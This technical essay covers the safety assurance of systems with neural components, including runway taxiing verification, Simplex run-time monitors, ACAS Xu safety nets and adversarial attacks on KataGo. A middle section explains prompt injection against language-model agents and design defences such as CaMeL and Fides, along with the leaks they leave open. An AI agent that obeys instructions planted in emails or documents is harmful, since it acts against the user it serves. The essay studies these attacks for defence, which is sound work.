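In the simplest version, the aircraft is left of centre, central or right of centre, with borders 2.7 metres from the centreline. It points left, straight or right, with borders at about 12 degrees. It must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. The network can report nine combinations, and the controller responds with one of three commands:

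| Reported position | Reported as pointing left | Reported as straight | Reported as pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Central | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right of centre | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Combine the controller and the aircraft's motion, and let the network report anything at any time. Mark every state that breaks a safety rule as an error.
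2. Work backward, and also mark the states from which no report can prevent an error.
3. Hide everything that the assumption is not allowed to mention. If the same sequence of visible events could end either safely or in an error, count it as an error.
4. Add the sequences that the modelled part never produces, and place no restriction on them.
5. Delete the errors. The sequences that remain form the weakest assumption.

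Suppose the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would exceed the permitted angle, so it has to turn left. Three of the nine reports produce that command, and two of them are wrong. If the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, all nine reports are safe for the moment, because the aircraft still has time to recover.

Păsăreanu and colleagues turn these conditions into a specification for single images that states which reports are acceptable for each true position and heading. They prove that the modelled aircraft stays safe if the network always meets this specification. Because the specification allows harmless mistakes, its error set is smaller than if every inaccurate report counted as an error.

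The difference can be large. For one version of the network, Păsăreanu and colleagues list how often each true state leads to each report. Their figures imply that when the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, the report is exactly correct about 31% of the time and safe about 74% of the time. The other 26% of reports would be dangerous. This calculation treats errors in position and heading as independent, as their model does.

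The assumptions are also small. The simplest has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. With the position divided into 101 ranges, the model had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

This method doesn't show that the network satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that it does, so they suggest checking the network's outputs during operation and stopping the system if one violates the assumption. They used 11,108 images to estimate the chance of such a stop, applying a method from their earlier *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). That chance approaches 100% as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network.

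The aircraft usually doesn't know its true position, so the version used in operation relies only on the reports. This works because, in the model, the reports determine the commands, and the commands determine exactly how the aircraft moves from one range to another, so the check is a form of dead reckoning. A real aircraft might skid or drift within a range, and the guarantee covers this only if the model includes such motion.

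### Bounding the estimation error

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) also leaves out the images. It assumes only that each estimate is within a stated bound of the true value, and it analyzes the case where the error at every moment is the worst that bound allows.

For each state, a program computes the smallest distance from failure that the errors can cause in the time left. At the final moment, this is the distance to the runway's edge. The program then works back in time, always choosing the errors that move the aircraft towards states with less margin. If the result for a starting state is positive, the aircraft is safe from there under any errors within their bounds. The steering rule is simple enough for the program to find the worst errors exactly, and each calculation takes at most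 two seconds.

Lin and colleagues took the error bounds from a set of test images. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline and taxis for 20 seconds, they proved the usual steering rule safe using bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the test errors. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the proof failed for this rule but succeeded for others with different steering constants, so the method can also help engineers choose a more tolerant controller.

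About one test image in 300 still caused an error outside the proven bounds. If a run used 20 images and these errors were independent, about 6% of runs would contain at least one. A single such error wouldn't necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof wouldn't cover that run. The bounds also describe errors on simulated runway images, so they may be too small in other conditions.

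### Limiting what text can influence

For text, there is no equivalent of p and θ to generate the inputs from. Anyone who can send an email can put any sentence in it. This matters for a *language-model agent*, a program in which a language model reads text and decides which tools to use, such as a calendar or an email account. The model may mistake a sentence in someone else's email for an instruction from its user, an error called *prompt injection*. Because the model will sometimes make this mistake, some designs limit its consequences.

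Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) present such a design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next, so any sentence in the notes can affect any later action. CaMeL plans first and reads afterwards:

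1. A *privileged* model sees the user's request and the list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program: fetch the notes, extract an address and a document name, fetch the document, and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The privileged model doesn't see the contents of the notes.
3. To extract the address, the program calls a *quarantined* model, which reads the notes but has no tools. It must return a value of the requested type, in this case an email address.
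4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy forbids the action, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the separation into two models in 2023. It prevents the notes from adding a step to the program, but they can still supply a wrong address, and the correct program would then send the document to the wrong person. With the labels, a policy can allow the email only if the recipient already has permission to read the document.

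CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text cannot make the agent take an action that the program doesn't contain or send data anywhere the policy forbids, whatever the text says and however badly the quarantined model misreads it. The quarantined model is still unsound, and its reachable set is as large as before, but the design makes forbidden tool calls unreachable. This protection depends on the interpreter and the policies, which people can inspect and test like other software.

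Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force (the first version reported 67%), while an undefended agent completes 84%. Some of the loss is unavoidable. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, the plan has to depend on the email, which CaMeL prevents.

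CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't rule out false summaries, which can mislead the user without any forbidden tool call. The privileged model can still misunderstand the request and write a bad program without outside influence. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, even if the user has pasted in text from elsewhere. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if these require approval too often, users may start to approve everything.

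Private information can also leak indirectly. If a program takes some action only when a secret value is "yes", anyone who observes the action learns the secret. CaMeL has a strict mode in which anything computed inside such a branch inherits the condition's labels. This prevents some indirect leaks, but not others, such as those through the time a program takes to run.

### Planning one step at a time

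CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before it has seen the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a more flexible agent that chooses one action at a time. Fides labels all data for *integrity* (whether the source is trusted) and *confidentiality* (who may read it). It can then allow a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone influenced the decision to take it.

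A simple version of this would soon become useless, because once the planning model had read one untrusted web page, all its later decisions would count as untrusted. Fides therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a restricted question about it. If the question is yes-or-no, the text can influence the plan by only one bit. If the planner reads the text itself, its later decisions count as untrusted, but it can still take actions that don't require trust.

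Costa and colleagues use this to sort tasks by how much the plan depends on the retrieved data. Forwarding a report requires no knowledge of its contents. Forwarding it only if it mentions a deadline requires one restricted answer about its contents. Carrying out the report's instructions requires the text itself, and no labelling scheme can allow this while keeping the text from influencing the actions.

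*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs based on the same principle, some of them much simpler. In one, the model only translates a request into an item from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and it recommends designs that fit a particular application.

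### Modelling inputs or restricting their influence

A model of the inputs can support a claim about the outcome, such as that the aircraft stays on the runway, but only for inputs the model includes. Restricting influence gives a guarantee that holds for every possible input, but it doesn't show that the outcome is good. For example, CaMeL can ensure that a document goes only to people who are allowed to read it, but not that it is the right document.

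Restricting influence is therefore the better choice when other people write the inputs, since they have no reason to stay within a model of what inputs to expect. But the system must be able to do its job while ignoring most of what the input might suggest. An email assistant largely can, as CaMeL's modest performance loss on AgentDojo shows, but an aircraft taxiing with only a camera can't, because it has to steer by the image. Engineers can limit how sharply it turns, but they still need evidence about the images it will receive.

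The strategies can also be combined. When a quarantined model has to return a date or one of five options, the possible inputs to the next part of the system have a short, exact description, whatever the original text was. Engineers can then check that part for every value it could receive, much as with the primality test. The model may still return the wrong value for the text, so the check has to show that the system is safe even then.

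## Can a system be kept within the safe inputs while it runs?

A proof that a component never receives inputs that trigger its errors covers only the operating conditions specified in advance. Engineers can add a *run-time monitor*, which checks during operation whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold. The monitor is useful only if the system can respond safely when it detects a violation, so engineers usually pair it with a *fallback controller*, a simpler, trusted controller that takes over.

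*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which such a system probably saved a life. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that it was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The untrusted controller was the pilot, but the same arrangement works for a neural network.

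### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this type is the *Simplex architecture*. Normally, a fast or capable controller that nobody has proved safe runs the system. A monitor checks the system's state and the controller's commands, and a switch transfers control to a fallback controller when necessary.

The design depends on *recoverable states*, from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines them as a set that the system never leaves while the fallback controller is running. The set is therefore an inductive invariant, but only of the system with the fallback controller. That system is usually much easier to analyse.

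Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the system will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever the fast controller does until then. If so, the fast controller keeps running. If not, the fallback controller takes over and keeps the system recoverable. Either way, the system is recoverable at the next check and, by induction, at every later one.

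This proof assumes nothing about the fast controller. The controller can err on many inputs, including reachable ones, because no error can take the system out of the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the fast controller grows more complex, and that developers can update the controller without repeating the proof. They still advise having some confidence in the controller, and intend the monitor to add to that confidence.

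*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that the fallback controller need not offer functions equivalent to the main controller's. For example, a car's fallback controller can simply brake until the car stops, even though this doesn't get the car to its destination.

### When the switch has to act

A system can become unrecoverable before anything visibly goes wrong. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time.

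Now take a car that drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, after a delay of half a second:

- distance covered during the delay: 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres
- distance covered while braking: 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres
- total: 50 metres

A monitor that acts at 45 metres acts too late. The car has 35 metres left when the brakes engage, and it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. If the car had been travelling at 18.8 metres per second, 45 metres would have been just enough to stop. The monitor therefore has to take both distance and speed into account.

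Even 50 metres is too little in practice. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks. If the fast controller can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared during the delay, the car reaches 22.5 metres per second and needs about 61 metres to stop. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 60 metres instead of the original 50. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, a common solution is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the system waits between checks.

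Larger margins make the switch act more often, and each needless switch loses some of the fast controller's performance. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this loss for mobile robots. They calculate the recoverable region for the current context while the robot is moving, and switch between several fallback controllers to give the fast controller a larger region to operate in. They report that the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

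A false alarm is especially disruptive if the switch it triggers is permanent. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to the neural network, and it retrains the network after an unsafe command. They tested it on a ground rover among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

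For some systems, nobody can prove a good fallback controller safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that should bring the system to a state where it can stay safe, and a monitor checks this sequence before the fast controller may act. If the check fails, the system carries out the last sequence that passed. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16s avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

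All these designs need to know the system's state. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour simple guards around untrusted AI, but they concede that a guard on a self-driving car may need machine learning to detect other vehicles. If the guard uses the same faulty camera network as the controller, it can calculate the braking distance correctly and still miss an obstacle. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting further guards around one that relies on machine learning, with conventionally engineered guards as the last layer.

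### Safety nets for collision avoidance

The collision-avoidance networks allow a more direct solution, because the lookup table gives the right answer for a finite number of situations. Before the flight, engineers can find the situations where the network's answer differs from the table's, and store the table's answers for only those. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation is in this store, called a *safety net*. If it is, the system uses the stored answer, and otherwise it uses the network's. The network still has errors, but the system never acts on those the safety net covers.

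Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built the first such system:

1. They divided the possible situations into boxes, with the table's grid points as corners.
2. For each box, a verifier determined which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. A box passed if each of these was also the table's advisory at one of the corners.
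4. The safety net stored the part of the table that covers the boxes that failed.

A fast, approximate verifier took about 15 minutes for each network design, and slower, exact verifiers then took 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it could not decide. In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that advisory. In the others, it may give any of the corners' advisories, so the requirement is slightly weaker than matching the table exactly. But it applies to every point inside a box, not just the grid points.

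*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety nets, which are the stored parts of the table, needed only 162 and 39 kilobytes in the two best configurations. The networks took about 122 and 218 megabytes, much more than the 3 megabytes of the original 45 networks but far less than the 4 gigabytes that Damour and colleagues give for the full tables.

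This result applies only when the two aircraft have already lost vertical separation and fly at constant speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. Damour and colleagues justify these speeds by saying that they are the worst case "most of the time" and that the advice is similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. That is a reason to start with these speeds, but it doesn't prove the result for others. Allowing the speeds to vary would increase the number of boxes from 304,000 to about 36.8 billion. At the time per box of the fastest exact run, the same computer would need over 600 years to process them.

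Christensen and colleagues published a second study in August 2026. They trained new networks for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the simplified systems that Julian and Kochenderfer had built, then simply ran them on every grid point and stored each wrong answer:

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
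| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored answers | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On an ordinary processor, the horizontal system took 20 microseconds on average to answer, and the vertical one took 46. The aircraft needs only one answer per second. The method also works with a bad network, but it needs a larger store.

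Christensen and colleagues describe these sizes as a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and more than one for the vertical system. But they compare the simplified systems with the full system's table, which takes at least 4 GiB. Because the grid is regular, a plain array could store the best advisory for each point in one byte, without coordinates. This would take about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, so for these small problems the safety nets are larger than an exact list of the advisories they reproduce.

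The vertical system uses about 280 bytes for each stored answer. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a better storage format would need only 17, which would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. At 17 bytes per error, a safety net takes less memory than a one-byte array only if the network is right on at least 94% of the points, even before counting the network's own memory. The networks in the study meet this condition, but it is unknown whether networks for the full system would. The exact decision diagrams that Boniol and colleagues built for the real horizontal tables take only about 12 MB.

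The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- **Situations between grid points.** The system moves each situation to the nearest grid point before it looks up an answer. The guarantee says nothing about whether that answer suits the actual situation.
- **Speed and range.** In the horizontal system, both aircraft fly at exactly 200 feet per second, and the range stops at 56,000 feet. The standard requires about 85,000 feet for aircraft that approach head-on.
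- **Size.** A grid of similar fineness for the real ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the table, compared with 53,792 here.
- **Hardware.** Rounding differences between processors can swap two advisories with almost equal scores, so engineers need to repeat the check on the flight computer or show that it calculates identically.

Like the decision diagrams, a safety net also copies any bad advice in the table, so it still needs its own closed-loop check.

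### Checking that the world still fits the model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for detecting, while a system runs, when its real surroundings depart from the model used in a closed-loop proof. The method starts with a proof in differential dynamic logic that every run of the model is safe. A theorem prover then turns the model into a formula that compares two successive measurements. The formula is true only if some run of the model leads from the earlier measurement to the later one. If it is true, the proof covers what has just happened. The difficult work happens before deployment, so the running system only has to insert measurements into the formula.

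Mitsch and Platzer use a water tank as their example. Suppose it can hold 100 litres and contains 99. A controller sets the flow at least once every two seconds, and the flow can be at most 1 litre per second in either direction. To prevent an overflow, the controller must keep the inflow to at most (100 − 99)/2 = 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three monitors for such a system.

The *controller monitor* checks a command before it takes effect. If the controller commands 0.8 litres per second, the monitor rejects the command and a safe default replaces it.

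The *model monitor* checks afterwards whether the tank behaved as the model predicted. After two seconds at 0.3 litres per second, the tank should contain 99.6 litres. If the sensor reads 99.9, the tank hasn't overflowed, but either water is entering from a source the model omits or the sensor is wrong. The proof no longer applies, so the fallback controller takes over.

The *prediction monitor* allows for such deviations in advance, as long as they are bounded. Suppose engineers assume the true inflow can exceed the commanded one by up to 0.1 litres per second. The original model predicts a final level of 99.9 litres for a command of 0.45, which would be safe. With the deviation, the level could reach 100.1 litres, so the monitor rejects the command.

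As Mitsch and Platzer point out, a check for water above 100 litres detects the problem only after the tank has overflowed. The model monitor can also be too late by itself, because it detects a deviation only after the deviation has had an effect. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) similarly explains that a system can discard a bad command before it reaches the valves or motors, but cannot undo a physical change in the same way. The prediction monitor is therefore necessary for a guarantee. It requires a limit on how far reality can depart from the model, and Mitsch and Platzer say no guarantee is possible without one.

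*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applied this method to a neural network that drives a simulated car on a highway. Its safety condition extends the braking distance calculation to a moving car in front. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second and the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the front car stops after 25 metres. The rear car needs 50 metres, as before, so the gap must be more than 25 metres.

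The condition can serve as a monitor that replaces an unsafe command with a fallback. It can also serve as a *shield*, which selects the safe action that the network ranks highest. A shield interferes less, because the network's second-ranked action is often acceptable.

The full method should use this shield only while the surroundings match the model. In early experiments, the simulator differed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the model monitor and checked only whether the current state satisfied the proof's invariant. This kept the shield in use but gave up part of the evidence that the proof applied.

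They also found that the simulator's default settings contradicted its written specification, under which "brake" always slows the car. In the simulator, the command only lowered the target speed by one step, so a car driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. A monitor based on the specification would have approved this command as safe. Prebet and colleagues found the mismatch by examining the network's possible actions by hand, and then trained a new network with direct control of the brakes.

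### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Usually no formula relates one camera image to the next. Many developers therefore train a detector to recognise inputs unlike those the component was trained on, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*. If the detector flags an input, the system can ignore the component's answer. Developers hope that the component errs only on unfamiliar inputs.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can miss a network's errors, as the collision-avoidance networks show. Christensen and colleagues trained their networks on every grid point in the table, but the vertical networks still get over 800,000 of those points wrong. Even a perfect detector would flag none of them, because none is unfamiliar. The safety net catches them all because it records where the network is wrong.

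Detectors also commonly flag inputs that the network handles correctly. For example, a runway with fresh paint may look unfamiliar. If a camera takes 20 images per second and the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of them, false alarms will occur every five seconds on average. Joris Guérin and colleagues make a similar argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* and propose judging a monitor by whether it catches the component's errors.

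There are also limits on how well a detector can learn even its own task. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, training on more familiar examples alone cannot guarantee that a detector will get close to the best possible performance for its type, whatever unfamiliar inputs appear later.

Suppose each input is a single number, and familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1. If the unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3, the best detector accepts everything up to 1. If most of them lie between 0.9 and 1.1, it may be better to reject everything above 0.9. The training examples are the same in both cases, so they can't show which rule is right. Fang and colleagues found that learning can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, but they proved that it succeeds under certain restrictions,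 for instance on the number of possible inputs.

These results rule out a general detector that is guaranteed to catch every kind of input nobody thought to collect. A developer who knows that fog is the main danger can still collect images of fog and train a detector for it.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue that two common ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs do not directly measure whether an input is unfamiliar. The first flags inputs that the network labels with low confidence, but a network can have low confidence on a familiar input and high confidence on an unfamiliar one. The second compares the network's internal features for an input with those for the training examples, but a network trained to tell cats from dogs may have learned no features that would distinguish a completely different object. Li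 and colleagues argue that larger models and more data do not solve this problem.

An alarm from a detector is therefore useful evidence that something may be wrong, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the reachability premise holds. Like every other monitor, a detector also has to raise the alarm early enough for the system to respond. If the camera network on an aircraft becomes unreliable in fog, the alarm has to come while the aircraft can still stop or steer without the camera.

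### Driver assistance outside its design domain

The conditions in an operational design domain can be much easier to check than whether an image is familiar, but developers don't always have the system check them. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Tesla said in the owner's manual that the steering function was meant for limited-access highways, where no traffic crosses, but the cars let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

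In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019, another Tesla using Autopilot hit a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, also killing the Tesla's driver. According to the NTSB's 2020 report, Tesla told investigators that such limits did not apply to Autopilot because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

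The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, found that these were not isolated cases. In 2022, it reported on 106 Autopilot crashes that it had reviewed in detail. In about a quarter of them, the main factor was use in conditions for which the manual warned of limitations, such as other types of road, or rain and ice. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. (Many of these concerned inattentive drivers, not the type of road.)

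Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and stricter checks on the driver through a software update. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this was enough. It cited crashes that had happened after the update, and noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. If users can switch a monitor off, it keeps the system within the safe inputs only for users who were likely to stay within them anyway.

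These findings show that a sentence in a manual is poor evidence about the reachable set. They don't show how many crashes a strict limit would have prevented, since some drivers might have crashed without Autopilot too. A safety argument that excludes crossing traffic is weak if Autopilot can be used on any road, and a car with a map and satellite positioning can usually determine what type of road it is on.

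In these cases, US authorities acted after the crashes, through investigations, recommendations and a recall. Some other countries apply UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024 and sets requirements that must be met before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers must define the limits within which a driver-assistance system works, and the car must monitor whether the driver is engaged.

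### Checking the output instead

Some systems don't have to assume anything about their inputs, because they can check each answer before using it. The check must take much less computation than finding the answer, and it must never accept a wrong one. The component that finds the answer can then be unsound on any number of inputs.

A *certifying algorithm* returns evidence with each answer so that a simple program can check it. For the claim that 2047 is composite, the factors 23 and 89 are sufficient evidence, since anyone can multiply them. Evidence that a number n is prime takes more work. One form consists of the prime factors of n − 1 and a number a with two properties:

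- aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n.
- For each prime factor q of n − 1, the power a⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᐟ𐞥 leaves a different remainder.

Such a number exists only if n is prime. For n = 31, the factors of 30 are 2, 3 and 5, and a = 3 works: 3³⁰ leaves remainder 1, while 3¹⁵, 3¹⁰ and 3⁶ leave 30, 25 and 16. (The checker also has to confirm that the listed factors are prime, which it can do in the same way.)

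The fast test with base 2 wrongly accepts 2047 as prime, but no program could produce this evidence for 2047, because it is composite. Widening the input type, for example from 32 to 64 bits, can't make the check wrong as long as the arithmetic doesn't overflow. However, the program has to factor n − 1 to produce the evidence, which can take far longer than the fast test. Checking answers therefore suits problems where the evidence is easy to produce and check.

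Proof checkers follow the same principle. In a system such as Lean, a person or a language model can write a proof by any method, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A model that writes a hundred wrong proofs and one right one is still useful, because the kernel rejects the wrong ones. The user has to trust the kernel and confirm that the formal statement expresses what they meant, because the kernel will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

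The evidence can also be so large that checking it takes a lot of computation. When Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer in 2016 to solve a problem about Pythagorean triples, the full proof took up about 200 terabytes.

A system can also correct an output that fails a check. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds a final step to the collision-avoidance networks. This step changes the scores whenever the best advisory would break one of the ten Reluplex properties. It guarantees that all 45 networks satisfy the relevant properties, provided that in every situation at least one advisory satisfies them all. But four of the ten properties fail on at least one lookup table, so the correction can replace the table's advice. Satisfying the properties also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will stay apart.

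To guarantee that a controller is safe, a check would have to predict the consequences of each command. The controller monitor in ModelPlex and the switch in Simplex do this, but they need a model of how the vehicle moves, so the guarantee again depends on assumptions about the world. A controller also needs a fallback action for when the check fails, because an aircraft in flight can't just stop, as a theorem prover can when it finds no proof.

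## Does the premise hold when something searches for the errors?

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, came out in 2019. Many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their games, but apparently none of them exploited a type of position that it badly misjudges. Then researchers trained a second program to search for KataGo's mistakes, and that program beat KataGo in almost every game.

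Those positions had always been legal, so the search left the reachable set R unchanged, but KataGo ran into its errors more often. If a component has no errors on reachable inputs, a search can't find any. But many safety arguments rest on a weaker claim, such as that the errors are rare or that years of use have covered everything in R, and these arguments can fail when something searches for the errors. An opponent may carry out the search, but so may the system's own training process or a program generator rewarded for fast code.

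### Go programs and positions outside their training

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. It picks each move using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the size of this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

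In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it could not access the network's weights.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing while that could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

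Repeating the training against the repaired program produced an adversary with a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| none | 100% of 1,048 |
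| 4,096 visits | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow for a practical defence.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, so it beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific error. Training it took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but others can use the strategy without repeating that training. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela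 Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. An attacker can therefore search for errors in a public program and try them on a private one.

### Defences that stop only the known attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, for about half as long as before, it won 47% of games against the same network when the network used 4,096 visits.

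Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. They asked whether anyone could make a program lose through a blunder that a human would avoid, and how much computation it took to find a winning attack. They used these criteria because perfect play is too hard to compute, so they couldn't check a program against a full specification.

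| Defence | Result against the original ring attack | Result against a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made ring positions | never loses | loses 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | loses a few per cent | loses 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A transformer in place of the usual network type | loses 2.5% at 512 visits | loses 78% at 65,536 visits |

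The researchers tested the transformer because earlier Go programs all used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points first and so might misjudge a large ring. The transformer also lost to the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself is rarely pushed into strange positions.

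The nine rounds of training did make the program harder to attack. One fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Most successful attacks still used a ring, with differences that a human would find unimportant. A completely new attack on the first defence induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

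According to Tseng and colleagues, teaching a program to withstand one fixed attack takes little computation. In their alternating scheme, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to withstand them, so they suggest looking for faster ways to generate many different attacks. Until somebody finds one, a program's success against past adversaries is weak evidence that it will withstand future ones.

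This also limits a later, more hopeful result. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 recorded games of the ring adversary, the estimated probability that an attack succeeds fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But recorded games are a fixed attack, and the earlier defences had also done well against fixed attacks, so a newly trained adversary would be a harder test.

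In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes his play in the deciding game as calm and territorial rather than a trick, and quotes him as unsure whether he could beat the program consistently with that advantage. The best human needed two stones to outplay KataGo, whereas the researcher who knew its weakness could give it nine and still win, although the researcher played an earlier version that had not trained against the ring attack. A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie remarked in a livestream, rather than showing in a recorded match, that people can still beat the top programs by playing deliberately absurd moves, even after giving nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report.

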